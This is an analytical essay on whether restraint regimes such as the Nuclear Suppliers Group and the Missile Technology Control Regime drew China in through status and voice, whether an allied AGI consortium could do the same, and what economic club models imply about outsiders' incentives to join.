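# Restraint regimes and capability-pooling clubs: what draws a rival power in

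## Supplier regimes, joint AGI projects and the argument about China

A supplier regime is a group of governments that export a sensitive technology and have agreed on common guidelines, rather than a treaty, for selling it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, drones, and the parts and know-how that go into them. Both are restraint regimes, meaning groups whose members agree to limit what they sell or do.

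In a capability pool, by contrast, members combine money, people and equipment to build a capability, and then share it among themselves. Researchers have proposed such a pool for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States and its partners would build the technology together, with rivals, mainly China, outside at the start.

According to one argument, China moved toward the supplier regimes because they had something to offer a rival power, whereas an allied AGI consortium would have nothing comparable to offer.

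### How a supplier regime works

A government that refuses a dangerous sale on its own may only hand the order to a competitor, so suppliers need to act as a group. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), describes the NSG's guidelines as a common standard among countries that compete for the same global market. Each supplier regime has guidelines that set the conditions for an export and a control list of the goods those conditions apply to.

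The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of talks among suppliers after India's 1974 nuclear test. The NSG's own account, which doesn't name India, says the test showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The first guidelines appeared in 1978. They cover items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. These items make up the Trigger List, so called because exporting one triggers a requirement for safeguards, the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The buyer's government must also give a formal assurance that the use is peaceful, and must not pass the item on without the seller's consent.

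In 1992 the group added a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also help make a bomb. Iraq had sought such goods, which the earlier rules did not cover, to build Trigger List items itself.

The Group of Seven industrial countries founded the MTCR in 1987. It sorts its control list by danger. Category I contains complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, reports how Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained these numbers. Five hundred kilograms is the mass of a fairly unsophisticated nuclear weapon, and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought anyone was likely to use one.

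Members are supposed to refuse Category I exports except on rare occasions. They decide case by case on Category II exports, which cover less sensitive parts and materials, as well as complete missiles that can reach 300 kilometres with any payload. The guidelines forbid outright only the export of factories for making Category I items.

Neither the NSG nor the MTCR has a formal secretariat or any power to license exports. Each government writes the guidelines into its own law and decides on each export application, and the MTCR has no provisions for checking whether members comply. When one member refuses an export, it notifies the others, and any member considering the same sale is expected to consult it first. In the MTCR this is called the "no-undercut" policy, and it partly solves the problem of a competitor taking the refused order. Some pressure also comes from outside the regime's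 own rules. The United States backs the missile guidelines with a sanctions law, while other members have taken a quieter approach, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

Both groups decide on new rules and new members by consensus, so a single member government can block a change to the control list or keep an applicant out. The MTCR considers whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, whether its commitment looks likely to last, and whether it has and enforces export controls grounded in law. Meeting these criteria does not entitle an applicant to join.

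A country can also become an adherent, which means it pledges to follow a regime's guidelines without being a member. A government adheres to the NSG's guidelines by writing to the head of the IAEA. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence*, nobody in the group verifies the pledge and it brings "no rights or privileges", although applicants for membership must already have adhered. The MTCR created a formal status for adherents in 2014 and now lists four of them (Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia). Adherents thus accept the same restraint as members but have no seat at the meetings where members decide what that restraint will be. A pledge can still bring benefits outside the regime. Israel gave one to the United States, and as Spector explains, this exempts Israel from possible sanctions under American arms export law.

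The rules do not entitle members to technology either. The MTCR's guidelines make no distinction between exports to members and exports to non-members, and its members have affirmed that none of them is entitled to another's technology. The NSG also applies its guidelines to sales among its own members. Unlike adherents, members exchange information with one another, take part in decisions, and have whatever standing membership brings.

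In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. It applied the same year to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 members, but has never become one. It has nevertheless agreed to apply the MTCR's guidelines.

### AGI and a joint project to build it

AGI is artificial intelligence able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that the system must do this work more cheaply than the relevant people, at any level of expertise. That is a higher bar than many people mean by the term. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* sets no cost condition and covers only cognitive tasks, at which the system must match the most capable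 humans. On either definition, a government with such a system could add skilled labour by adding computers, so its rivals would care who had it.

The 2026 note defines a joint project as one that several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee. This would exclude a private company that sells its models to many governments, and a treaty that only regulates private companies. An allied AGI consortium is a joint project among the United States and its partners.

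The usual argument for pooling starts with cost. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that by 2030 the computing cluster for a single leading training run could require hundreds of billions of dollars and as much power as a city of a million people. Allies could share that cost. They also have things the United States needs: chipmaking in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. In return they would get access to the trained models and some influence over the project, though Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions.

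Belfield finds CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a poor model in one respect. Adversaries can work together there because its physics has little military use, whereas advanced AI has a great deal. Belfield therefore calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" and looks instead to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost.

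Governments have so far agreed to much more modest steps. In June 2026 the United States and Japan announced a $1 billion partnership under the Genesis Mission, an American programme on AI for science. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) describes eleven teams drawn from laboratories in both countries. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a declaration called the Kyoto Vision. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the signatories promised to widen researchers' access to advanced AI, data and computing. China is not among them. The partnership pools some resources, but for using AI in science, and the declaration does not set up a joint project to build AGI.

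### The argument in five premises

The argument depends on two things a club can give its members besides goods or money. One is status, meaning recognition by other states as a responsible or leading power. The other is voice, meaning a real say in making and changing the club's rules.

1. **The supplier regimes asked their members to forgo sales.** A country that joined accepted that it would turn down some orders it could have filled. "What the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked of China and gave it" tests this for nuclear exports, and "The missile regime: an offer refused and an application turned down" tests it for missiles.

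2. **The regimes paid for this in status and voice.** The MTCR tells prospective members that they will take part in decisions and so help set "the international standard for responsible missile non-proliferation behaviour". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) gives international legitimacy as a reason to join, and suggests that membership may also make a country's existing long-range missiles look more legitimate to the other members. How much of this China stood to receive is a matter for the same two sections.

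3. **That payment drew China in.** This is a claim about causes. It requires that China moved toward the regimes in order to get status and voice, and not merely that it got some along the way. For the MTCR, which never admitted China, the premise can mean at most that the prospect of payment drew an application. The section on the NSG tests the premise where China did join, and the section on the missile regime tests it where China did not.

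4. **An allied AGI consortium asks for no comparable restraint, and it concentrates capability among allies.** "Why outsiders gain from restraint and lose from pooling" sets out why this difference should matter to a country on the outside. "What an allied AGI consortium would leave a rival to gain" then tests the premise against actual proposals. A good deal hangs on the word "comparable", since Forethought's plan would have members stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

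5. **So the incentive is gone.** This is the conclusion, and it needs an assumption that the other premises do not supply: that a consortium could not attract a rival by some other means, such as a share in what it builds. "Rivals left outside earlier technology pools, and China's response to Pax Silica" tests it against the record, including China's reaction to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the supply chain for AI and chips. The sections "Designs that give a rival a stake in the project" and "Designs that put mutual restraint beside the project or in its place" ask what could bring an incentive back.

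### Wanting to enter and being let in

The phrase "incentive to join" covers both whether the outsider wants to enter and whether the members will let it in. Both are necessary in a club that decides by consensus, and the reasons for each may have little to do with each other.

India, for example, wanted to join both regimes. Italy vetoed its application to the MTCR in October 2015, and India became a member in June 2016, after what NTI calls a "deal" with Italy. The United States supported India's bid for the NSG from 2010 onward, but the group was divided. One difficulty, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains, is that India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and so does not meet a core criterion for membership. Nothing in this history suggests that India's interest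 in joining depended on how the members responded.

China's case is similar. It applied to the NSG on 26 January 2004 and opened talks with the MTCR on 10 February. Kerr and Boese, in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, reported at the time that American and foreign officials did not consider Chinese membership certain. The NSG then admitted China, but the MTCR did not. China had sought to join both, so the membership lists alone do not show which regimes it wanted to join.

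The five premises are about what an outsider wants, not whether the United States and its partners would admit China to an AGI consortium if it asked. The proposals differ on admission. Belfield rules out a joint project with China, while Forethought would encourage China to join, though not as a founder, because it presumes Washington would refuse that. The two questions probably affect each other in practice, since a government that expects a refusal has less reason to do what is needed to qualify.

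The members of a restraint regime can get much of what they want from an adherent, a country that follows the rules without joining, because a dangerous sale is as useful to them when an adherent refuses it as when a member does. A supplier regime can therefore change what a rival does without bringing it inside. A capability pool has no obvious equivalent, since a country that stays out adds nothing to the pool by behaving well. The members would have to want something else from that country, such as a halt to its own most advanced training runs, and find something to offer in return.

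## Why outsiders gain from restraint and lose from pooling

When countries form a club, they often leave the countries outside it better or worse off, which is called the club's external effect. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, define this effect by how adding one member to a club changes the welfare of those still outside. The effect is positive if at least one outsider gains and none loses, and negative if at least one loses and none gains. They use either label only where the sign is the same for every possible club, and real clubs will often not meet that condition.

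A restraint regime benefits outside suppliers, because they can fill the orders its members refuse. A capability pool harms outside rivals, because it makes its members stronger competitors. The fourth premise of the argument about China relies on this difference. In the simplest models, however, the harm gives a rival more reason to join a pool, not less, and the members lose interest in having it join.

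### How economists sort clubs

In work published in 1997, the economist Sang-Seung Yi sorted clubs by whether they help or hurt outsiders. Output cartels, whose members agree to produce less, help outsiders by raising the price at which outsiders sell. Coalitions that provide a public good, such as cleaner air, also help outsiders, because people enjoy the good whether or not they helped to pay for it. Research coalitions whose members cut their own costs hurt outsiders, as do customs unions, whose members drop tariffs among themselves and charge everyone else a common tariff.

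Whether outsiders gain or lose from a club affects who wants to join or leave it. *Stable Organizations with Externalities* (Currarini 2002) explains this for a member considering leaving. If the other members would carry on without it, leaving a cartel is tempting and leaving a trade area is not. If the club would dissolve, the reverse is true, because a former cartel member could no longer profit from the others' restraint.

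Much also depends on the rules of entry. Under open membership, anyone who meets the terms may join, while under exclusive membership the existing members decide. The NSG and the MTCR are exclusive because they admit members by consensus. In Yi (1996), *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition*, members gain and non-members lose whenever a customs union forms. Regional unions help bring about global free trade if any country may join, but they can hinder it if every member has to agree to admit a new one.

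### Three suppliers who agree to sell less

Suppose three suppliers sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus the total amount sold. Each supplier chooses its own sales, taking the others' sales as given. If the other two sell R in total, a supplier earns the most by selling (120 − R)/2. Three independent suppliers therefore sell 30 each, the price is 30, and each earns 900.

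Now let two of them restrain their sales together, as if they were one seller. The market then has two sellers in effect. Each sells 40 at a price of 40 and earns 1,600, which gives the two restrained suppliers 800 apiece and the outsider the full 1,600. If all three restrain together, they sell 60 in total at a price of 60 and earn 1,200 each. (The example puts numbers into a three-firm merger that Marini (2009), in *Games of Coalition and Network Formation*, works out in general form.)

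The outsider gains 700 from a restraint it doesn't join. Joining would then reduce its earnings by 400, so it will stay out unless somebody compensates it by at least that much. The two members would gain 400 each if it joined, or 800 together, so any compensation between 400 and 800 leaves everyone at least as well off. The compensation doesn't have to be money, and in the argument about China it is status and voice.

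But a club can hold together without outside help only if its earnings cover the total of what each member could get by leaving alone, which is the test that Eyckmans and Finus use. Each of the three members could get 1,600 by leaving while the other two carried on. Their claims total 4,800 against earnings of 3,600, so no division would satisfy them all. The members could pay the last supplier to join and then find that an existing member wanted to leave. Even the original pair makes no commercial sense, since its members earn 800 each and would earn 900 with no club.

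Supplier regimes probably survive this because their members want to stop certain weapons from spreading, whereas a cartel's members want to raise prices and earn more. A refused sale is therefore worth something to a regime's members beyond its effect on the price. They may accept a commercial loss, and they may also be willing to pay more than 800 to bring the last supplier in.

Membership rules can also help. If one member's departure dissolved the club, a supplier that left would earn 900 instead of 1,600, so it would do better to stay and earn 1,200. Marini finds that the three-member club is stable under that rule, but that no arrangement is stable if the remaining members stay together.

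Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, reach a related result for clubs in general that benefit outsiders. They compare six sets of rules and find that agreements are easier to sustain when membership is exclusive, and easier still when forming the club requires more consensus. Their earlier study of environmental treaties, *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (2003), called this counterintuitive, since one might expect open membership to help a treaty that needs more signatories. One explanation is that members who control entry can keep out a newcomer whose arrival would tempt someone else to leave. So the consensus rule in the NSG and the MTCR may help hold them together, even though it looks like an obstacle to growth. A stable club can still be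 small, however, and may not include every important supplier.

### The same suppliers pooling what they know

The pooling example has the same three suppliers and the same price rule, but adds a production cost. A supplier working alone has a unit cost of 40. If two suppliers share their technology, each has a unit cost of 30, and if all three share it, the cost falls to 24. They share only technology and still compete for sales.

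When all three suppliers are selling, the price is one quarter of the sum of 120 and their three unit costs. Each supplier sells an amount equal to the gap between the price and its own unit cost, so its profit is that gap squared. With no pool, the price is (120 + 40 + 40 + 40)/4 = 60, the gap is 20, and each supplier earns 400. With two in the pool, the price falls to 55. Each insider then has a gap of 25 and earns 625, while the outsider has a gap of 15 and earns 225. With all three in the pool, the price is 48, the gap is 24, and each supplier earns 576.

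| Arrangement | Restraint: each member | Restraint: outsider | Pooling: each member | Pooling: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No club | – | 900 | – | 400 |
| Two in the club | 800 | 1,600 | 625 | 225 |
| All three in the club | 1,200 | – | 576 | – |

The outsider loses 175 when the pool forms and would gain 351 by joining, so it needs no payment to join. The insiders lose 49 each by admitting it, so if they can refuse, they will unless it offers them at least 98 in total. The outsider could offer up to 351, so a bargain is again possible, this time with the outsider paying the insiders.

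These numbers count against the fifth premise, which holds that the incentive to join is gone. The outsider has good reason to want a place in the pool, but the members have no reason to invite it. Nor do they need to offer it status or voice to persuade it to join, since it already wants to. If the example is any guide, an allied AGI consortium would differ from the supplier regimes mainly in what its members wanted from China, and only secondarily in what China wanted from them.

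The insiders' reluctance to admit newcomers is a general result in Yi (1998), *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*. In this model, each firm starts with one unit of a productive asset, and members of a joint venture can use each other's assets. When ventures form or merge, the profits of all firms outside them fall. When a large venture admits a newcomer, the existing members gain the use of one more unit, while the newcomer gains the use of the whole pool. The newcomer catches up with the existing members, who can lose more in sales than they save in production costs.

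Under open membership the members can't prevent this. Anyone in a smaller venture does better by moving to a larger one, so identical firms all end up in the same venture. This is also best for buyers, because it minimizes costs and prices. If joining requires the members' agreement, the venture usually stops growing before it includes every firm. In one version, where a firm's unit cost is inversely proportional to the assets it can use, the venture always leaves out exactly one firm when the industry has three to seven. In another, with four firms, exclusion reduces the total benefit to firms and buyers to 21.5 percent below its maximum.

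Yi had real disputes in mind. Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, alleged that the Visa network had harmed it by denying it membership. Visa answered that its rules protected its past investments and that admitting Dean Witter would weaken competition between the two card networks. In another case, three groups competing to set the American standard for high-definition television merged in 1993, at the strong urging of the Federal Communications Commission. Open membership of this kind needs someone with the authority to enforce it, and no regulator has that authority over the United States and its allies. If they built an AGI consortium with open membership, they would be doing so by choice and against their own interest as the model defines it.

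Insiders' willingness to admit a newcomer depends heavily on how much it brings. In the example, the second supplier lowers the insiders' unit cost by 10, but the third lowers it by only 6. If the third also lowered it by 10, to 20, the insiders would earn 625 with or without it. If it lowered the cost by more than that, they would want to admit it even without payment. Yi similarly finds that when each additional asset is worth sufficiently more than the one before, everyone ends up in one venture, even though the members could refuse newcomers. A rival with something the pool badly lacks is therefore in a much better position than one that duplicates what the members already have.

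### When payment is not enough

The outsider in the example can afford its entry fee, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose two suppliers in a pool cut their unit cost to 10, and adding the third would not lower it further. The insiders would then earn 1,225 each and the outsider 25. With all three in the pool, each would earn about 756, so the outsider would gain about 731 while the insiders lost about 938 between them. The outsider would therefore not be willing to pay enough to cover the insiders' loss.

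Yi's explanation is that a firm far behind sells very little, so bringing it up to the members' level saves little on its current output but lowers the price a lot. Some of the benefit goes to buyers, who are not party to the deal. The further ahead a pool puts its members, the harder it may be for an outsider to buy its way in later. On this reasoning, a rival that hopes to join an AGI project on good terms should want to settle those terms early.

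A firm that cannot get in may also be able to form a second association with other excluded firms. In a version of the model that Marini takes from Francis Bloch, a large number of identical firms split into two associations, the first with about three-quarters of the firms and the second with the rest. This cannot happen in the three-supplier example, because a single outsider has nobody to pool with, but a rival power with partners of its own could pool with them.

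Open membership may not bring everyone in either when firms differ. Belleflamme (1998), in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, considers four firms whose costs fall by different amounts with each additional partner. If these savings are 1, 3, 5 and 6, the last three firms form an association and the first chooses to stay out, because joining would reduce its competitors' costs by more than its own. If the saving of 3 is changed to 2, no arrangement is stable, because some firm always wants to move. States differ much more than firms in a textbook market, so the prediction that open membership brings everyone in is one of the weaker parts of the theory.

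### Relative gains

So far, the suppliers have cared only about their own profits. Rival powers often care about relative gains, meaning their gains compared with a rival's. To include this, we define each side's payoff as its own profit minus w times a rival's. At w = 0 it ignores the rival, and at w = 1 it would give up one unit of its own profit to reduce the rival's by one.

Take the pool first. The outsider gains 351 by entering, and the insider that it regards as its main rival loses 49, which the outsider counts as a further gain of 49w. It will therefore make concessions worth up to 351 + 49w. Each insider loses 49 and also sees its rival gain 351, so it needs 49 + 351w in compensation, and the two together need 98 + 702w. Suppose too that the concessions do not themselves change anyone's relative standing, as might be true of a favour in some unrelated area. A bargain then exists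 only if

351 + 49w ≥ 98 + 702w,

which simplifies to 253 ≥ 653w, so w can be no higher than about 0.39. (If the outsider counts both insiders' losses, the limit rises slightly, to 0.42.) Two sides can both gain from a shared project, in other words, and still fail to agree on one, without either being especially hostile.

The same test does not change the result for the restraint regime. A supplier that joins loses 400 while its main rival gains 400, so it asks for 400 + 400w. Each of the two members gains 400 while the newcomer's profit falls by 400, so together they will pay up to 800 + 800w. The most they will pay is twice what the newcomer asks, whatever the value of w, because concern about relative standing raises the newcomer's demand and the value of its restraint to the members by the same proportion. This may be the most important difference between the two kinds of club when the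 outsider is a strategic rival.

The limit of 0.39 depends heavily on the assumption about concessions. Suppose the outsider makes a concession of size T that counts in full on both sides, lowering its own standing and raising the insiders'. The outsider will then accept any T for which T(1 + w/2) is at most 351 + 49w, while the insiders need T(1 + 2w) to be at least 98 + 702w. Some T meets both conditions whenever 253 ≥ 253w², which holds for any w up to 1. A concession that itself narrows the rival's advantage can therefore make a bargain possible where a favour in an unrelated area can't. For an AGI consortium, a halt to the rival's own most advanced training runs would be such a concession, though it is also the kind a rival is least willing to make.

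The examples leave out a lot. They have only one round of sales, whereas a lead in AI might compound, which would make it matter more whether a rival catches up. They assume that everyone keeps the bargain, but members of a pool might reasonably fear that a newcomer would learn what it wanted and leave. They also take each supplier's technology as given, although somebody has to pay to develop it. Yi acknowledges this last omission. If latecomers can always join, the founders may invest less at the start, which is a reason to charge latecomers a fee even where nobody wants to exclude them.

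A market model also leaves out accidents that harm everybody. If a joint project made such an accident less likely than a race would, outsiders would benefit, and that benefit could outweigh their competitive loss. The numbers are useful for working out the direction of the incentives, but the thresholds are not estimates of anything about China or the United States.

### When a pool leaks

A pool hurts outsiders only as far as its members can keep what they develop to themselves. In Yi (1998), *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, much of what a coalition learns reaches the firms outside it, so they can free-ride on its research much as they would on a cartel's restraint. A coalition of all the firms would be best for society, but it rarely forms, whether membership is open or exclusive. Exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research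 across the industry. Government subsidies can widen participation by making it less attractive to wait outside.

In the three-supplier example, the two insiders have a unit cost of 30, which is 10 less than working alone, and some share of this saving now leaks to the outsider. If 40 percent leaks, the outsider's unit cost is 36 and each insider earns 576, the same as if the outsider were in the pool. Above 40 percent, the insiders would prefer the outsider to join. At two-thirds, the outsider earns 400, as it did before the pool existed, and any further leakage makes it better off than it was then. If the whole saving leaks, the outsider earns about 506 and would gain only 70 by joining, compared with 351 if nothing leaks, so a required contribution above 70 would keep it out.

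A leaky pool thus resembles a restraint regime, because its members want the outsider to join and the outsider is comfortable staying out. "What an allied AGI consortium would leave a rival to gain" examines the empirical question of how much capability would leak from an AGI consortium.

### Clubs that do some of each

Real clubs may restrain sales and share advantages at the same time, as when a supplier regime also eases trade in parts among its members. Suppose three suppliers each have a unit cost of 40 and earn 400 with no club, and two of them then jointly restrain their sales. If the regime leaves their costs unchanged, the outsider's profit rises to about 711. If easier trade cuts the members' unit cost to 30, the outsider earns about 544, still more than with no club. When their cost falls to 20, half the original, the outsider is back at 400, and below that it loses more from the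 members' cost advantage than it gains from their restraint.

Under their written rules, the NSG and the MTCR are much closer to restraint regimes than to pooling clubs, since neither entitles a member to another member's technology. If membership made purchases easier in practice, a rival supplier would have had a second reason to join, similar to the reason states join a customs union.

Whether restraint helps or hurts an outsider also depends on whether the outsider competes with the members or buys from them. When members refuse to sell reactors to a country that rejects safeguards, a competing supplier gains an order and the would-be buyer loses the reactor it would have bought from them. By the strict definition, such a regime has neither a positive nor a negative external effect, because it helps some outsiders and hurts others. A country that both sells and buys nuclear equipment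 can gain and lose at once. An agreement among allies to stop selling advanced chips to one rival is also a restraint regime in form, but the rival is the customer, so it loses.

Pools can be just as mixed. A joint project that published its research on preventing AI accidents would provide a public good to countries outside it, even if it kept its most capable models to itself. Forethought's plan also includes some restraint, since members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. A rival would face fewer separate efforts, but the joint project would probably be stronger than any of them. Whether the rival gained would depend on how much the members gave up compared with how much faster the joint project moved.

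## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked of China and gave it

China agreed to most of the NSG's restraints before it joined in 2004. It made its biggest concession, ending new nuclear sales to Iran, in a bargain with the United States, and the NSG's rules did not require it. Joining added one substantial obligation, to stop supplying countries that keep some of their nuclear facilities closed to inspectors, though China could still finish an existing reactor deal with one of them, Pakistan. Status and a say in the group's decisions probably help explain why China took this last step, but they explain much less of its earlier restraint.

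### The road to membership

In the 1980s China exported heavy water to Argentina and India and enriched uranium to Brazil, all without safeguards, according to *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Yuan 2002). It also reportedly gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two devices. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and then said it would require safeguards on all its nuclear exports. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992. By July 1993 it had committed to reporting all its imports and exports of nuclear material to the IAEA, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

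In 1995 the United States first suggested that China join the NSG. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, described the exchange at a congressional hearing on 18 May 2004, ten days before the group admitted China (House Committee on International Relations, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, 2004).

Washington had asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that works out what the NPT requires of them. Wolf said China chose the Zangger Committee "for an obvious reason". China was supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma. The IAEA would inspect the reactor itself, but Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities. The NSG, unlike the Zangger Committee, requires buyers to accept them.

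In 1995 China could have joined the more demanding group, with whatever extra recognition and influence that brought, but it preferred to keep Pakistan as a customer. Pakistan was also an ally, so China stood to lose more than the price of a reactor. Still, the choice puts a rough limit on how much China valued status and a say in the group at the time.

China soon made other commitments. In 1995 Pakistan obtained about 5,000 Chinese ring magnets, parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, for a laboratory outside safeguards. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist unsafeguarded facilities anywhere. In September 1997 it issued nuclear export regulations with a control list that Wolf called "substantively identical" to the NSG's Trigger List. It joined the Zangger Committee the next month.

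China issued rules for dual-use goods in June 1998. According to Wolf, Chinese negotiators had said that drawing up a list would take too long, and an American colleague, Dick Stratford, offered them the NSG's list, which already existed in Chinese. They answered that they couldn't slavishly copy others, but Wolf said the list they published matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations". China was therefore using the group's lists six years before it had any say in them.

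Yuan testified in October 2001 that China remained critical of the NSG and had declined membership. The following spring, China told the group informally that it might be interested in joining. In 2003 the members agreed to pursue Chinese membership, and China applied in January 2004. The group accepted it at a meeting in Gothenburg on 28 May, and membership took effect on 10 June.

### The 1985 agreement and the sales to Iran

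The United States could offer China nuclear cooperation that did not depend on the NSG. The two governments initialled a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1985, and it entered into force that December. But American companies could not export under it until the president certified that China met certain nonproliferation conditions, and no president did so for twelve years.

*Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) calls the offer to activate this agreement the "principal lever" on China's nuclear trade with Iran. China had planned to sell Iran two 300-megawatt power reactors and a plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In September 1995, China's foreign minister told the Americans that the reactor sale was off. In October 1997, on the day Presidents Clinton and Jiang met in Washington,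 China promised in confidential letters to provide no new nuclear assistance to Iran. Clinton then made the certification, and the agreement took effect in March 1998.

The NSG's rules did not require this concession. Iran had accepted full-scope safeguards and the IAEA then considered it compliant, so the rules would not have barred the reactor sale. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, says the promise went beyond international standards and that the United States agreed to implement the 1985 agreement in exchange for many of China's recent policy changes.

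It is less clear that China wanted the agreement for the technology. Several Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that senior leaders gave up the Iranian deals mainly to improve relations with Washington. China's nuclear industry had not pushed hard for the agreement, because it could already get reactor technology from countries such as Russia, France and Canada. China and Iran blamed technical and financial differences for the end of the reactor sale, but an American negotiator recalled discussing a face-saving way for China to withdraw. Chinese officials continued to call the sale "suspended".

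American influence may also have changed what China believed. In *Reluctant Restraint*, a book on China's policy since the early 1980s, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a lasting part both in China's changed behaviour and in its gradual recognition that proliferation was dangerous. If so, some of China's later restraint did not depend on getting anything in return.

### What membership added

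After joining, China rewrote its nuclear export regulations. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the new versions made full-scope safeguards a condition of export and introduced a "catch-all" principle, which extends controls to unlisted goods that might end up in a weapons programme. A Chinese policy paper of December 2003 had already discussed catch-all controls, so full-scope safeguards were the main new element.

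| Date | What China accepted | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | No help to foreign nuclear facilities outside safeguards | An American threat of sanctions over the ring magnets |
| September–October 1997 | Export regulations based on the NSG's list, Zangger membership, no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | A presidential summit and activation of the 1985 agreement |
| June 1998 | Controls on dual-use nuclear goods | Part of the same bargain |
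| May 2004 | Full-scope safeguards as a condition of export | NSG membership, with an exemption for existing contracts |

The new condition probably reduced China's trade very little. Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons already have to accept full-scope safeguards, so the condition mainly rules out sales to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined. China had sold India low-enriched uranium for its Tarapur reactors in 1995, but Pakistan was the important customer. Yuan had suggested in 2001 that China was resisting full-scope safeguards because it feared losing markets, though few markets were at stake.

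Membership also obliged China not to undercut other members by taking orders they had refused. RUSI's *China inside Nuclear Suppliers Group*, written by a Greek air force colonel who worked on export controls, treats this duty as the most important change, because other governments had accused China of taking such orders. Unlike the safeguards condition, the duty could affect a sale to any country.

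### The reactor China kept

The NSG lets new members complete contracts they signed before joining, a practice known as grandfathering. Wolf, who chaired the group in the spring of 2002, reported that year that China had shown interest in how the group handled existing contracts. Chinese officials in Vienna asked again in the autumn of 2003, which Wolf called "a sure sign of serious intent".

In May 2004, less than three weeks before the Gothenburg meeting, China announced that it would build a second reactor at Chashma. Later that year, Zaborsky reported in the article *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that China's narrow reading of the rules had angered many NSG members. China argued that it had announced its plans three weeks before joining. (Zaborsky writes of two reactors, but Wolf spoke only of one, Chashma II.) Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, an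 American group that tracks the arms trade, asked what the Chinese were "really giving up" if they could still supply a country like Pakistan.

Members of Congress raised the same problem with Wolf. Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, asked whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he was not aware that anyone in the government had asked for it, though the United States had asked China for "prompt information" on every project it wanted to grandfather. Ackerman compared proceeding without the contract to letting someone into his house on their word that they had a warrant. Wolf replied that Washington could not stop the deal in any case, that the IAEA would inspect the reactor, and that China had offered to give the group details that the guidelines did not yet require.

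Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the scope of the Pakistani contract in writing, so that China could not later justify more cooperation as "follow on contracts". China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan and maintained that its earlier agreements covered them.

The NSG's rules required China to give up new nuclear business with Pakistan, but the exemption let it keep Pakistan as a customer, the relationship that had kept it out of the group in 1995. The argument's first premise, that the regimes asked their members to forgo sales, is correct for the NSG's rules, but the exemption spared China most of the immediate loss. The exemption was itself an inducement, unrelated to status or voice, and the questions in 2002 and 2003 suggest that it mattered to the decision.

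### Why Washington wanted China inside

Wolf supported China mainly because he thought it should follow the same rules as every other nuclear supplier. He also thought membership would increase the pressure on China, since several dozen governments, rather than the United States alone, could question a doubtful export. Chinese officials would regularly hear the views of 40 other countries, and "that can only help", he said. He pointed out that China had cooperated in the Zangger Committee for seven years.

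Henry Hyde, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether China might hinder the group's work, a serious risk when one member can block a decision. Lantos doubted that Beijing controlled its own companies. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, noted that Russia had belonged to the NSG for years and still made exports that alarmed Washington. He feared that admitting China would whitewash similar behaviour. The United States had sanctioned Chinese companies only the month before, although Wolf said most of those cases did not involve nuclear goods. Zaborsky reports that John Bolton, then the under secretary of state for arms control, and some Defense Department officials also privately opposed China's admission.

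Ackerman thought the administration was giving membership away. "They want in," he said, so Washington should first make China press Pakistan to tighten its export controls. Wolf answered that membership did not provide that much leverage, and that adding conditions at the last moment could end the existing cooperation on nuclear exports.

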